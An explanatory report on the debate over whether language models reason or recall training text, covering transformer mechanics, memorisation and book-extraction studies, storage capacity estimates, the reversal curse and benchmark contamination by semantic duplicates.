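# Do language models reason, or do they recall similar training texts?

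## What is the dispute, and how does a language model produce its next word?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The models answer examination questions, write working code and solve mathematics problems, and researchers disagree about how they do it. One explanation is that the models learn general procedures in training and apply them to each question. The other is that they retrieve training texts that resemble the question and adapt them.

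In this report, recall means producing an answer from stored content specific to that question or a very similar one. Reasoning means reaching an answer through intermediate results, by a procedure that also works on inputs the model has not stored. Neither definition requires consciousness or a correct answer, so a pupil who makes a mistake in long division is still reasoning.

### Who holds which view

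The best-known sceptical statement comes from linguistics and AI ethics. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" found in its training data. In this account, the model combines forms according to probabilities, hence "stochastic", and without any reference to meaning. Bender and colleagues argue that a language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, but the training data contain only the forms, so a model that learns from those data has no access to the meanings. They say that readers supply the coherence they find in the output, because they habitually look for an intention behind any text in a language they know.

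Bender still holds this view. In a 2026 interview with El País, *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna*, she says that language models only manipulate form. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applies the point to reasoning. She argues that the system models how word forms are distributed in text and repeatedly outputs likely next words, which the people who test it mistake for reasoning. She also objects that claims about capabilities extrapolate from finite test sets and are unsupported without a theory of how the system produces the right outputs.

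Kambhampati (2024), a specialist in automated planning, argues for a view closer to recall in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*. He calls the models "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model predicts each word from the few words before it, while GPT-3.5, by his count, used about 3,000 tokens. He describes what a language model does as approximate retrieval. Unlike a database, which returns a stored record exactly, a language model rebuilds a completion word by word from probabilities, mixing stored material. On this account, the mixing produces both new wording and invented facts, so new wording is not evidence against retrieval.

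Kambhampati accepts that pattern-finding often gives correct answers. He calls such shortcuts "reasoning" only if the system can also establish from first principles that its guess is right, which is a stricter standard than the definition above. His group has since studied the newer "reasoning models", which write long intermediate text before they answer. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, regard the resulting gain in accuracy as beyond dispute, but they deny that anyone has shown that the intermediate text leads logically to the answer.

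Researchers on the other side report that language models learn procedures. Some look inside the models for circuits, sets of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Others argue from behaviour. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) gave several models written descriptions, without example sentences, of invented languages whose rules go against the patterns of ordinary text. Each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and most rules were followed by most models. They conclude that surface statistics, meaning which words tend to occur near which, cannot explain the behaviour. They claim only an existence proof, and say they are not trying to show that the models are general reasoners. Puzzles about invented languages also exist on the web, so the result is stronger evidence against the crudest version of the parrot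 view than against approximate retrieval.

The philosophical paper *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) accepts that language models still resemble parrots in one respect, their loose connection to truth, but argues that the comparison no longer fits models that work through a problem. It also warns that people who think of the models as parrots may underestimate what they can do.

### From a sentence to the next word

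Nearly all current language models use a network design called the transformer. Suppose a model receives the unfinished text "A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each. In total she has".

The software first splits the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token's vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. At each position, this vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running list of numbers that every later layer reads and adds its result to.

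Attention layers move information between positions. Each consists of several attention heads, and a head works out three vectors at every position from the residual stream there: a query, a key and a value. The query stands for what the position is looking for, the key for what a position has to offer, and the value for the information that gets passed on. The weight that position i gives to an earlier position j (or to itself) is

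aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / [exp(qᵢ · k₁ / √d) + … + exp(qᵢ · kᵢ / √d)]

Here qᵢ · kⱼ is the dot product of query and key, which is large when the two vectors match, and d is the number of entries in each vector. The head scores every position so far by how well its key matches the current query. It then exponentiates the scores to make them positive and divides each by their total so that the weights sum to 1. These last two steps are called the softmax. Three positions with scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then averages the value vectors in those proportions, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream. In the baker's sentence, one head might bring information about "4" and "12" to the final position, where the model has to predict what follows "has".

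A feedforward layer, also called the MLP, comes next. It works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, suppresses most of the negative ones, multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length, and adds the result to the residual stream. Somewhere in these layers, the model has to turn "4 trays" and "12 each" into something like 48. The layers might retrieve a stored product or calculate it by some method of multiplication, and the description so far fits both.

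The model repeats this pair of layers, often dozens of times. At the end, it converts the vector at the last position into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a final softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "48" gets most of the probability, the program will probably pick it. The program then appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

Training sets the numbers in all the matrices. The model predicts each next token in a huge body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the actual next tokens slightly more probable. This produces a base model, which developers then tune to follow instructions and, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to give answers that people prefer. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a further stage for reasoning models. The model writes intermediate text and an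 answer, a program checks the answer, and training makes outputs with correct answers more likely, even if their intermediate steps are wrong.

### Why "computation or statistics" is a false choice

Reasoning and recall can't be separated by calling one computation and the other statistics, though people often describe the dispute that way. A model uses the same attention and feedforward layers to recite the opening of a famous speech as it does to multiply, so recall is computation too. And if a model has learned to multiply, it learned the procedure from regularities in its training data, so the procedure has a statistical origin.

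*Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical study, points out that saying a model predicts likely tokens describes its task but leaves open which algorithm performs it. Zimmerman and colleagues observe that almost anything counts as pattern matching if patterns can be as abstract as one likes. The reasoning and recall explanations differ over what the model stored during training and how far it applies beyond the texts it came from.

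Reach comes in grades. Take the question "A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 15 rolls. How many are left?" The answer is 48 − 15 = 33, and a model might get there in any of these ways:

1. It recites. The training data contain this very question with its answer, and the model reproduces "33".
2. It adapts a near-duplicate. The data contain a florist with 4 vases of 12 tulips who sells 15. The model swaps the nouns and keeps the 33.
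3. It applies a known procedure to new numbers. The baker now has 7 trays of 36 and sells 58. No stored text gives the result, but the model multiplies to get 252, subtracts, and answers 194.
4. It combines procedures in a new way. The baker has her original 4 trays of 12 and sells 4 rolls in each hour from 1 to 12 whose number is prime. The model has to pick out five primes, work out that she sells 20 rolls, and subtract to get 28, although no training text joined prime numbers to bakery stock.

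Reciting and adapting count as recall, and applying and combining as reasoning. The boundary is not sharp, since a model could store a template with slots for small numbers and fail on large ones. We also can't tell from a correct "33" whether the model recalled or reasoned. Kambhampati compares this to the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidates asked had to think, but today a good answer mostly shows that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions.

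The same difficulty affects an older prediction. A contributor to *Hunting undead stochastic parrots*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, recalls that the 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU*, which Bender co-wrote, predicted that no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". Models now do so easily, which contradicts the prediction. But this doesn't show that they add, because the sentence "three plus five equals eight" must occur many times on the web.

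### Why a lookup table cannot be the whole answer

The simplest form of recall would be a table that lists an output for each input. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation purely by looking up its replies.

A language model that gives sensible replies to newly written sentences cannot be finding each of them whole in a table, because there are far more possible sentences than a training set could hold. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰ strings of 20 tokens, or about 10⁹⁴. A training set of ten trillion tokens has at most 10¹³ places where such a string can begin. Most of the 10⁹⁴ strings are gibberish, but even if only ten continuations make sense at each step, there are 10²⁰ sensible strings, ten million times as many as the training set could hold. Many questions are also much longer than 20 tokens. *Representation in large language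 models* uses the analogy of a multiplication table that runs from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12 and so has no entry for 13 × 12.

The argument does not rule out interpolation, which means estimating an answer from stored examples on either side of the question. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) equates pattern recognition with the principle that similar inputs should yield similar outputs, and treats step-by-step reasoning as a very different kind of generalisation. For example, a system that stores 12 × 12 = 144 and 14 × 12 = 168 can find 13 × 12 without multiplying, because the midpoint, 156, is the correct answer. The same method gives the wrong answer for 13 × 13, because the midpoint of 12 × 12 = 144 and 14 × 14 = 196 is 170, not 169.

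So interpolation can go well beyond the stored examples and still be wrong when an exact answer matters. It is also much closer than a lookup table to what the sceptics mean by approximate retrieval, so the counting argument does not refute their view.

### What each explanation predicts

The oldest test is to alter the question. If the baker's numbers change, a model that relies on recall should often answer 33 anyway. If nonsense words replace the names of things, its accuracy should drop, because the question no longer resembles anything it stored. A model that applies a procedure should use the new numbers and lose little accuracy when the names change. Kambhampati reports that his group tried the renaming test on GPT-4 in 2023. The model had solved about 30% of problems about stacking blocks, but its performance on planning problems collapsed once the researchers changed the names of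 objects and actions. Conventional planning programs could still readily solve the renamed problems.

Results for later models are mixed. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that when the numbers in a question were changed and models wrote no new reasoning steps, their answers still matched the original question's answer in typically around 30% of cases. This happened less often when the models wrote new steps. When questions were reworded, at least one of ten sampled answers was typically right more than 70% of the time, even without new steps. The paper concludes that the models mostly recompute answers, with some memorisation.

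Such tests have two weaknesses. A drop in accuracy may mean that the model was relying on recall, but it may also mean that the model has a real procedure it can start only when familiar words cue it. Success proves little if the training data contain the same task in different words (a semantic duplicate). *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) notes that researchers usually treat success on tasks from the training data as a sign of memorisation and success on other tasks as a sign of generalisation. This convention is only as reliable as researchers' ability to tell which tasks are in the training data.

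The explanations also differ over which training documents matter. An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if one training document had more or less weight. If the model recalls, each answer should depend mostly on a few documents that contain that answer or something very close to it, and a question with different numbers should depend on different documents. If it reasons, each answer should depend slightly on many documents that show how to solve that type of problem, and the same documents should matter when only the numbers change.

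In an intervention, a researcher changes the model's internal activity or weights and observes the output. Suppose the model represents 48 before it subtracts the 15 rolls sold. If the researcher replaces the pattern for 48 with the pattern for 50, the answer should change to 35. A model that recalled "33" without calculating it would have no intermediate 48 to replace, so the same change should not shift the answer in this way. Researchers ran this kind of experiment on a small transformer trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board inside the model, and when they altered it, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board. However, Othello has a few fixed rules and a board of 64 squares, while a model trained on web text could have stored many answers outright.

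## How much training text do models store, and how do they retrieve it?

A simple way to test whether a model has stored a passage is to give it the beginning and see whether it reproduces the rest. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) turned this test into a definition. A string s is extractable with k tokens of context if it directly follows some k-token string p in the training data and the model, given p, outputs exactly s when the most probable token is chosen at each step. For example, if the data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable.

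Carlini and colleagues tested the GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They prompted each model with part of a passage from its training text, an 825-gigabyte public collection called The Pile, and checked whether it recited the next 50 tokens, about 127 characters. They chose a sample with many repeated passages to measure the effect of repetition. In this sample, a tenfold increase in model size raised the share of recited passages by 19 percentage points. The share also rose with the logarithm of the number of times a passage appeared in the training data. Lengthening the prompt from 50 to 450 tokens raised the largest model's share from 33% to 65%.

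To check whether larger models were just better at guessing, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on a different collection of text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%, so most of GPT-Neo's matches came from stored training text.

The percentages are much lower for ordinary text. On a random sample, the largest GPT-Neo model recited the last 50 tokens of a 1,000-token passage 7% of the time, and Carlini and colleagues estimated that at least 1% of The Pile was extractable. Recitation also depends on how developers prepare the data. Developers of the later OPT models removed duplicates before training, and their 66-billion-parameter model recited less of The Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo did. But OPT's training data only partly overlapped with The Pile, which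 may explain some of the difference.

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. It also warns that a model may have stored a passage even if attempts to extract it fail.

### When a match is not memory

The GPT-2 comparison was a rough check, but Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, made such a comparison part of their definition of memorisation. They tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with a public training set, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 similar passages dated after its training ended. The model can't have memorised the later passages, so its success rate on them shows how often it gets a continuation right by prediction alone.

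Short matches are poor evidence of recitation. With 10-token continuations, the model matched 7.54% of the training passages, but it also matched 1.84% of the passages it had not seen. Without the unseen passages for comparison, all 7.54% would have looked like memory. With 50-token continuations, the model matched 0.74% of the training passages and almost none of the unseen ones.

The figure for computer code is similar. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) compared models before and after further training on a set of Python functions. The models reproduced between 0.3% and 1.0% of the samples almost word for word after the extra training but not before it.

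### Reciting whole books

Models store much more of some texts than others, which averages don't show. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. They moved through each book about 10 characters at a time. At each step they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly, by multiplying the probabilities of the individual tokens.

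They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because even a model that gave every correct token a probability of 90% would produce all 50 only 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5% of the time. In books published after the models were trained, the method found only copyright notices and popular quotations.

Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random Books3 sequences, but almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The researchers started with the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. D" and got a nearly exact copy of the whole Harry Potter book, which scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Their program fed the model's output back to it as the prompt, and supplied the next chapter heading whenever the model stopped at the end of a chapter.

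Model size also affects how much of an individual book can be extracted. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports a verbatim extraction figure for *The Great Gatsby* of 1.21% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 20.91% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Researchers have also extracted nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model that the public cannot download, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They tried only fourteen books, so the result is weak evidence of how common such extraction is.

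A model can also store text that it would almost never output. To detect such text, Cooper and colleagues set a threshold for each book at the highest probability that the model gave to any original passage in a newer book by the same author. These thresholds are far lower than the 0.1% used in the study of 200 books. By this more sensitive test, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was practical to extract word for word, even with 100,000 attempts at each passage. Cooper and colleagues therefore use "extractable memorisation" only for memorised text that someone could realistically get out of the model.

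### An upper limit on storage

Recitation gives a lower bound on what a model has stored. To find an upper bound, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small models on random strings of tokens (*How much do language models memorize?*, 2025). Random strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them.

Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Picking one of 2,048 tokens takes 11 bits, so a string holds 64 × 11 = 704 bits. After training, the researchers calculated how many bits they would still need to write down the strings with the model's predictions as a guide. The saving is the amount that the model has stored:

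stored bits = (number of strings × 704) − bits still needed

The saving grew as the researchers added strings, then levelled off. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, the limit was about 25 million bits, enough for roughly 36,000 strings. Across model sizes, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter.

Here is what that means for a model with 7 billion parameters:

1. The capacity is 7 billion × 3.6 = 25.2 billion bits. Dividing by 8 gives 3.15 billion bytes, or about 3.2 gigabytes.
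2. Morris and colleagues mention a model of similar size, with 8 billion parameters, that trained on 15 trillion tokens. At about 2.5 characters per token, the ratio in GPT-Neo's training text, this is about 38,000 gigabytes.
3. The text is about 12,000 times larger than the capacity.

The comparison is rough. Text compresses well, but even compressed to a tenth of its size, the training text would be about 1,200 times larger than the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues give a much lower figure for the size of the text, about 7,000 gigabytes, which is still more than 2,000 times the capacity. The comparison also assumes that a limit measured on models of up to 20 million parameters holds for one 350 times larger.

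Other methods give lower capacities. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented facts and found that they stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits, which they believe is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 bits per parameter when models had to learn random labels. Capacity depends on what the model has to store and how researchers train it, but by any of these estimates, the training text is far too large to fit in the model.

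A model does have room for a single book. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, or about 0.27 megabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model can store 31.5 gigabytes, so the novel would take up less than 0.001% of its capacity. This is why a model can recite entire books even though its average rate of recitation is below 1%.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text with duplicates removed. Once the text exceeded a model's capacity, the model stored less about individual passages and got better at predicting new ones. With enough text, it completed training passages no more often than unseen ones. The researchers suggest that a full model has to share information between passages, which leads it to learn general patterns. Famous books are an exception, because the web contains many copies and quotations of them.

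### Retrieving a single fact

A model can know where a person was born without being able to recite any sentence that says so. One explanation of how it finds such a fact starts with the feedforward layers. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva and colleagues pointed out that the two matrices in a feedforward layer can work as a memory. Leaving out some constants, the layer's output is

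FF(x) = φ(x · k₁)v₁ + φ(x · k₂)v₂ + … + φ(x · kₘ)vₘ

Here x is the vector at the current position. The keys k₁ to kₘ come from the first matrix, the values v₁ to vₘ come from the second, and φ is the function that suppresses most negative numbers. Training fixes these keys and values, whereas an attention head computes new ones from each text. If x matches the first key with a score of 3, the second with −1 and the third with 0.5, the layer adds roughly 3v₁ + 0.5v₃. Geva and colleagues conjectured that each key responds to a pattern in the text and that its value raises the probability of the words that tend to follow it.

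The formula describes every feedforward layer of this design, including one that does arithmetic, so it doesn't prove that a layer is a memory. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls knowledge retrieval "one interpretation" of the formula. Models can also store facts outside feedforward layers. *Physics of Language Models* reports that models without any feedforward layers still stored close to 2 bits per parameter.

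*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) proposes that a model completes a prompt such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in two steps. The model first gathers attributes of the subject at the position of the name, and an attention layer then extracts the one that completes the prompt. To test the first step, the researchers gave GPT-2's attention layers a version of the subject's vector from an earlier layer, before the model had finished adding attributes. The rate at which attention extracted the right attribute fell by up to 50%. In the second step, attention moved the correct attribute to first place from an average rank of about 1,000th in the subject's vector.

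*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) studied individual attention heads in this second step. Some heads attend mostly to the subject and extract its attributes, including irrelevant ones. Others attend mostly to the relation, here "plays the sport of", and raise the scores of words that fit it, whether or not they are correct for the subject. Mixed heads do both. The model adds up the scores from all these heads. Suppose the first group adds 2 points each to "basketball" and "Chicago", and the second adds 2 points each to "basketball", "football" and "tennis". "Basketball" then has 4 points and the other words have 2 each. If these were the only candidates, the softmax would give "basketball" a probability of about 71%.

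This is still recall, because the answer depends on stored content about Jordan, even though the prompt doesn't have to match any training sentence.

### The reversal curse

A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was, but language models often can't reverse a stored fact in this way. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each. When asked for the name that matched a description, the model was right 96.7% of the time if the training sentences had put the description first, but never if they had put the name first. In the second case, it also didn't assign the correct name a higher probability than a random one.

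Models can reverse a fact that appears in the prompt, because the prompt contains both names and the model can infer one statement from the other. To reverse a stored fact, the model must first retrieve it, and the cue it learned is the name at the start of the training sentence.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) explains mathematically why a simplified transformer trained only on "A is B" does not learn to produce A from B. The weights that lead from A to B are in one block of a matrix, and the weights that lead from B to A are in another. Training fills the first block and leaves the second at zero, so nothing in the weights favors A when the input is B.

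Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when they gave it the parents it had named, it identified the celebrity child only 33% of the time. They suspect that the web contains fewer sentences with the parent first, although they could not check GPT-4's training data. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, say that this failure to reverse facts persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because so many facts are rare. To remedy it, they also trained models on reversed text, keeping names intact.

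The reversal curse still appears under controlled conditions. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) reports accuracy near 0% after standard next-word training, including with Google's Gemma-3 4B. Training the model to restore hidden words raised accuracy to 45.0% on invented celebrities, but accuracy returned to 0% when the training never hid the name the model later had to supply.

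They then compared the model's internal activity for a fact and for its reverse. The two were far apart, and a simple classifier could not distinguish the difference between a fact and its reverse from the difference between a fact and an unrelated one. This suggests that the model had stored the reverse as a separate fact rather than learning to reverse facts, though the test could have missed a more complicated rule.

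The gap is smaller in large commercial models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that GPT-5 answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse ones. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions. The gap disappeared when models chose from a list of answers, and narrowed when they reasoned before answering. The paper concludes that models store the link in both directions but have trouble recalling it in reverse.

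The multiple-choice result has another possible explanation. If the list contains "Tom Cruise", a model can recall his mother's name and compare it with the one in the question. It would then need only the forward entry, from son to mother, to check the answer. Reasoning before answering may help in the same way, if the model generates candidates and checks each one.

The reversal curse may also come from how language models are usually designed and trained. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2026) report that a model with a different design overcame it without specially prepared data.

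Separate entries for each direction take up space, and a model has little space compared with the size of its training text. If the 7-billion-parameter model in the calculation above stored nothing else, it could hold about 36 million random strings of 64 tokens, which is about 0.015% of 15 trillion tokens. That is still enough for a very large stock of exam questions and answers, especially since real questions share wording and take up less space than random strings. Recall could therefore explain good answers to popular questions, but a model that also answers questions on obscure material has to do so without a stored copy of most of its training text.

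## Do near-duplicates in the training data explain benchmark scores?

Developers compare language models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers. One benchmark, MBPP, consists of short Python exercises that a beginner could do, and a model passes an exercise if its code gives the right results. Many benchmarks are public, so their questions, or very similar texts, can end up in training data, which researchers call contamination. A high score on a contaminated benchmark may come from recall.

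### Exact, near- and semantic duplicates

An exact duplicate contains a test item word for word. A near-duplicate repeats it with small changes in wording. A semantic duplicate gives the same task or its solution in different words.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a semantic duplicate from real training data. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, so that [1, [2, 3], [[4], 5]] becomes [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. The benchmark's own solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists, takes items off the end one at a time, then reverses the result. The training text contains a function that works from the front and calls itself whenever an item is another list. The two programs share very little code, but a model that has learned the second one can do the exercise.

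Developers try to remove test items from their training data, mostly with filters that look for matching strings. GPT-3's developers searched for shared runs of 13 words. Such a filter would catch an exact copy of the 17-word question "A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 15 rolls. How many are left?" But if a training text has "apiece" instead of "each", the longest shared run is eight words, and the filter misses the near-duplicate. A semantic duplicate might read "From four dozen rolls, the bakery sold fifteen. Find the remainder." It shares only the word "rolls" with the test question, so a string filter could catch it only by also removing a great deal of harmless text about rolls.

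### How much near-duplicates add to memorisation

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how well a model memorizes a passage when it trains on altered copies. They generated passages of 100 tokens, added a random half to a training set along with altered copies, and trained four small models further on it. They then tested how reliably the models' probabilities distinguished the added passages from the others, and worked out how many exact copies would have had the same effect. If ten altered copies have the same effect as six exact ones, each altered copy counts as 0.6 of an exact copy.

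A copy with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced counted as 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, depending on the model, and one with half its tokens replaced counted as 0.13 to 0.19. Paraphrases counted as only 0.13 to 0.34, although they kept the meaning. Copies with 15 tokens replaced at random counted as 0.43, even though such replacements garble a passage. Paraphrases that kept more of the original wording also counted for more, so these models seem to have memorized mainly the words.

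Near-duplicates are common even in text that developers have already cleaned. Shilov and colleagues took 100 passages that each occurred about 1,000 times in SlimPajama, a public collection of 627 billion tokens whose makers had removed near-identical documents. Each passage had roughly 4,000 further near-duplicates that differed by 14 edits or fewer. Some came from templates, such as Wikipedia articles on French communes that differ mainly in the name and a few facts. But the researchers chose passages with many repeats, so the count is weak evidence of how many near-duplicates a typical test question has.

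The low figures for paraphrases don't mean that a reworded test question is harmless. The experiment measured memory for wording, and a model can use a solution without remembering how the text phrased it. Larger models may also respond more to meaning. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, compared gradients, which are the directions in which training on a text would move a model's weights. For two texts with gradients g₁ and g₂, they calculated the cosine similarity:

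cos(g₁, g₂) = (g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| |g₂|)

The result is 1 if both texts change the weights in the same direction and about 0 if the directions are unrelated. In smaller models, a text and its translation were often no more alike by this measure than two unrelated English texts, because features such as the language had the most influence on the result. In more capable models, the text and its translation became consistently more alike, so training on both was increasingly like training on one of them twice.

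Kazdan and colleagues also found that very large collections contain more texts with close matches in meaning than the trend in smaller collections predicts, but they did not measure how these matches affect benchmark scores. Shilov and colleagues accept that larger models trained from scratch might remember meaning better than the small ones they tested.

### Searching the training data of Olmo 3

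Outsiders can rarely check for semantic duplicates, because most developers keep their training data private. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for its Olmo 3 models, and Spiesberger and colleagues searched about 260 gigabytes of it. The searched portion included all of the post-training data, which was used to turn the base model into an assistant, and a random 1% of the pretraining data.

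They looked for duplicates of items from four benchmarks: MBPP; CodeForces, a set of programming competition problems; MuSR, from which they used 250 murder mysteries; and ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 puzzles in which clues determine, for example, who lives in which house.

The researchers used a separate model to convert each text into an embedding, a vector that represents its content. They then found the training texts whose embeddings had the highest cosine similarity to that of each test item. For the two programming benchmarks, Google's Gemini 3 Flash classified each pair as a duplicate or not, and Gemini 3 Pro checked the pairs that Flash had flagged. Similarity alone would not have been enough to identify duplicates, since only 60% to 85% of even the most similar pairs were duplicates.

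Every MBPP exercise and 75.9% of the CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate among the 100 closest texts in each of the training datasets. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one. The researchers found no duplicates of the MuSR mysteries and few semantic duplicates of the ZebraLogic puzzles, but the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed this error.

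Spiesberger and colleagues consider their figures lower bounds, since they searched only a sample of the pretraining data and the judge missed some duplicates. But false alarms could also inflate the figures, because one match is enough to count an exercise as duplicated. On unrelated MBPP pairs that the researchers had labelled by hand, the first judge wrongly reported a duplicate about 5% of the time. At that rate, the chance of at least one false alarm among 100 unrelated texts is about 99% (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). The second judge should have removed many of these. For about 90% of MBPP exercises, the single closest text was already a duplicate, so the conclusion that nearly all of them have one seems sound.

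The definition of a duplicate is a bigger problem for the recall explanation. In 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of the MBPP pairs, the two texts posed different problems with the same algorithm as the solution. One MBPP exercise is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a string such as 100100. The problem in the training text is to find the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the exercise turns into the training problem, and the answer for 100100 is 3, from the stretch 00100. A model has to make this connection before it can use the stored solution. That is closer to applying a known procedure, which programming courses teach, than to adapting a near-duplicate.

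The researchers also ran several developers' filters on the duplicates they had found. The best filter, a search for shared strings of 50 characters that OpenAI used for GPT-4, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. All the filters together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. The Olmo team had already filtered this data, so the duplicates that are easiest to catch may have been missing from the test. Even so, a developer who reports removing test items by string matching has probably left most semantic duplicates in place.

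### Training a model on duplicates

Spiesberger and colleagues tested how duplicates affect scores by training the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct further on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote step-by-step solutions for Olmo to learn from. The researchers then tested Olmo on the original items from that half ("seen"), the items from the other half ("unseen") and, as a control, a related benchmark. They use the term "shallow generalisation" for cases where training on duplicates raises scores on unseen items but not on related benchmarks.

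The MuSR mysteries suit this experiment because a program generates each story from a tree of facts. The researchers could make semantic duplicates by generating a new story from the same tree, or from a version with changes to facts that didn't affect the solution. The table gives results for the most heavily changed MuSR stories and for paraphrased ZebraLogic puzzles. The last column compares scores on the control benchmark before and after training on these duplicates.

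| Benchmark | Before training | Exact duplicates (seen / unseen) | Semantic duplicates (seen / unseen) | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% / 87.3% | 87.5% / 87.9% | TrueDetective: 28.3% → 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 39.2% / 36.2% | ARC-Challenge: 50.1% → 49.3% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% | 55.1% / 53.6% | HumanEval: 55.3% → 67.0% |

On MuSR, the model improved by more than 20 percentage points. It scored about the same on the 125 mysteries whose duplicates it was trained on as on the other 125.

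Training on the non-duplicate texts with the most similar embeddings barely changed the MuSR score, which ended at 65.3% or 68.6% depending on the dataset. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that a shared topic does not explain the gain. Their evidence is limited because the closest texts had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 to the mysteries and came from data Olmo 3 had already trained on. The result makes it unlikely that just any extra training would have raised the score, but a fairer test of shared topic would use new murder mysteries from a different source.

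The quality of the written solutions also mattered. When the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote them, the student model reached about 82% instead of 86% or 87%. GPT-4.1 mini scored 84.0% on the mysteries and the stronger teacher scored 91.6%, so the student may have learned part of its teacher's method.

The other two benchmarks fit the pattern less well. Training on semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles hardly improved accuracy, and when the researchers shuffled the clues, replaced the categories and paraphrased the text all at once, accuracy fell to about 28%. They tentatively suggest that these changes made the training puzzles too different from the test puzzles. The unseen half was also contaminated, because Olmo 3 had already trained on copies of many of the puzzles.

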